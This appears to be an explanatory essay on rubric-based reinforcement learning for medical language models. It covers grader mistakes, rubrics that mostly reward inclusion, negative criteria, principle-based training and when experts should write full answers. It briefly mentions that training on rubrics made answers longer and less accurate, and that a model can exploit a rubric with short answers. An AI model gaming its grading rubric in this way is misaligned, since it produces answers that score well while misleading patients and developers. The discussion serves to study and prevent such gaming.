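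About a third of the mistakes came from giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. If a criterion says "tells the patient to stop the drug and call a doctor", a careless grader may accept an answer that only says to stop the drug. Experts can prevent some of these mistakes by writing a separate criterion for each requirement. Graders also gave credit for points that an answer only implied, or for mentioning the right subject without making the required point.

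A better grader did not solve the problem of omissions. When the three stronger models used the rubrics to compare medical answers, they preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubrics they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

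A possible reason is that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding something or on checking that a statement was true. After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria for inclusion, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the others than before. Nobody can list every false statement an answer might contain, though listing ten facts it should include is easy.

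Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. Their rubrics came from an automated collection, so physicians might have written better ones. HealthBench's criteria, which physicians wrote, are still imbalanced, but less so, with 76.1% of the weight on inclusion and 22.5% on avoidance or correctness. The judges without rubrics were also language models, so the result does not show that doctors would prefer the untrained model.

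Training on rubrics can shorten answers. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that training on reusable health criteria cut the average answer from 683 tokens to 364, and training on human-written rubrics cut it to 425. It warns that a model can exploit a rubric with short answers too.

Negative criteria can catch errors that experts anticipate. Agnoli and colleagues graded the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results against HealthBench's rubrics. Where a rubric had a criterion against a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries made that claim. A developer can also stop good content from outweighing a dangerous error. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) does this by reducing the whole score to zero for any safety-critical error. Under such a rule, Answer A could lose all 8 points for its claim about the supplement,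 but only if the grader recognised the claim as dangerous without the help of a specific criterion.

Experts therefore need to keep revising a rubric as the model changes. After each round of training, they could read some of the highest-scoring answers without looking at the criteria, and write new criteria for any faults they find. High-scoring answers deserve particular attention because training will make answers like them more common.

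### Writing principles for many questions

A single principle can cover thousands of questions, which is useful because no one can write a rubric for every possible question. Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, trains a model with a fixed set of general principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a principle, and the developer fine-tunes it on the rewritten answers. A model then uses the principles to choose the better answer in each pair, which supplies preference data without a person labelling each pair.

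The rules on uncertainty from *ClinAlign* are medical examples. Producing them took a lot of work, because physicians first had to correct rubrics for thousands of questions. Working through individual cases showed which rules were needed.

A principle does not supply missing facts, so a model told to check for drug interactions will still miss one it has never learned about. A principle may also be too rigid, or may conflict with another. "Avoid drugs that can narrow the airways in asthma" is a sensible rule, and the models in the labetalol case behaved as if they were following it, but the clinician who wrote the rubric wanted them to weigh it against the danger of uncontrolled blood pressure. Experts need to test each principle on cases where it might give the wrong answer, and add the exceptions they find to the guidance.

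A principle affects many answers, so a mistake in a principle can do more damage than a mistake in a single example answer. Disagreements among experts also matter more. For example, a rule that every reply about mental health must include a reminder that it comes from an AI would impose one psychiatrist's outlook on every user.

### When an expert should still write the whole answer

Reinforcement learning can reward a good answer only if the model writes one. If the model has probability $p$ of meeting a criterion each time it answers, the chance that at least one of eight answers meets it is

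$$1 - (1-p)^8$$

If each answer has probability $p$ of meeting a criterion, the chance that at least one of eight independent answers meets it is 57% when $p$ is 10%, but only 8% when $p$ is 1%. If all eight fail, an expert-written example can supply the missing behaviour, and a rubric can then make it more reliable.

The critical criteria that all three models failed in Ismail and colleagues' cases are natural candidates for expert-written answers, including the need to reconsider a diagnosis when a blood marker improves. But each model answered only once, so some of these failures may have been due to chance. Before paying for an expert's answer, a developer could have the model answer the same question 50 times. A rubric may be enough if the model sometimes succeeds. If it fails all 50 times, its true success rate is probably below 6%, and an expert's answer is more likely to be worth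 the cost.

The expert should see the same information as the model and write out the reasoning that leads to the decision. For the patient with heart failure, an answer that only stated the new diagnosis would teach the model very little about similar cases. A better answer would explain that the falling marker counts against the original diagnosis, give other possible causes of the symptoms, and name the test that would settle the question. Ismail and colleagues' clinicians drafted an ideal answer before dividing it into criteria, so the same work can produce both an example answer and a rubric.
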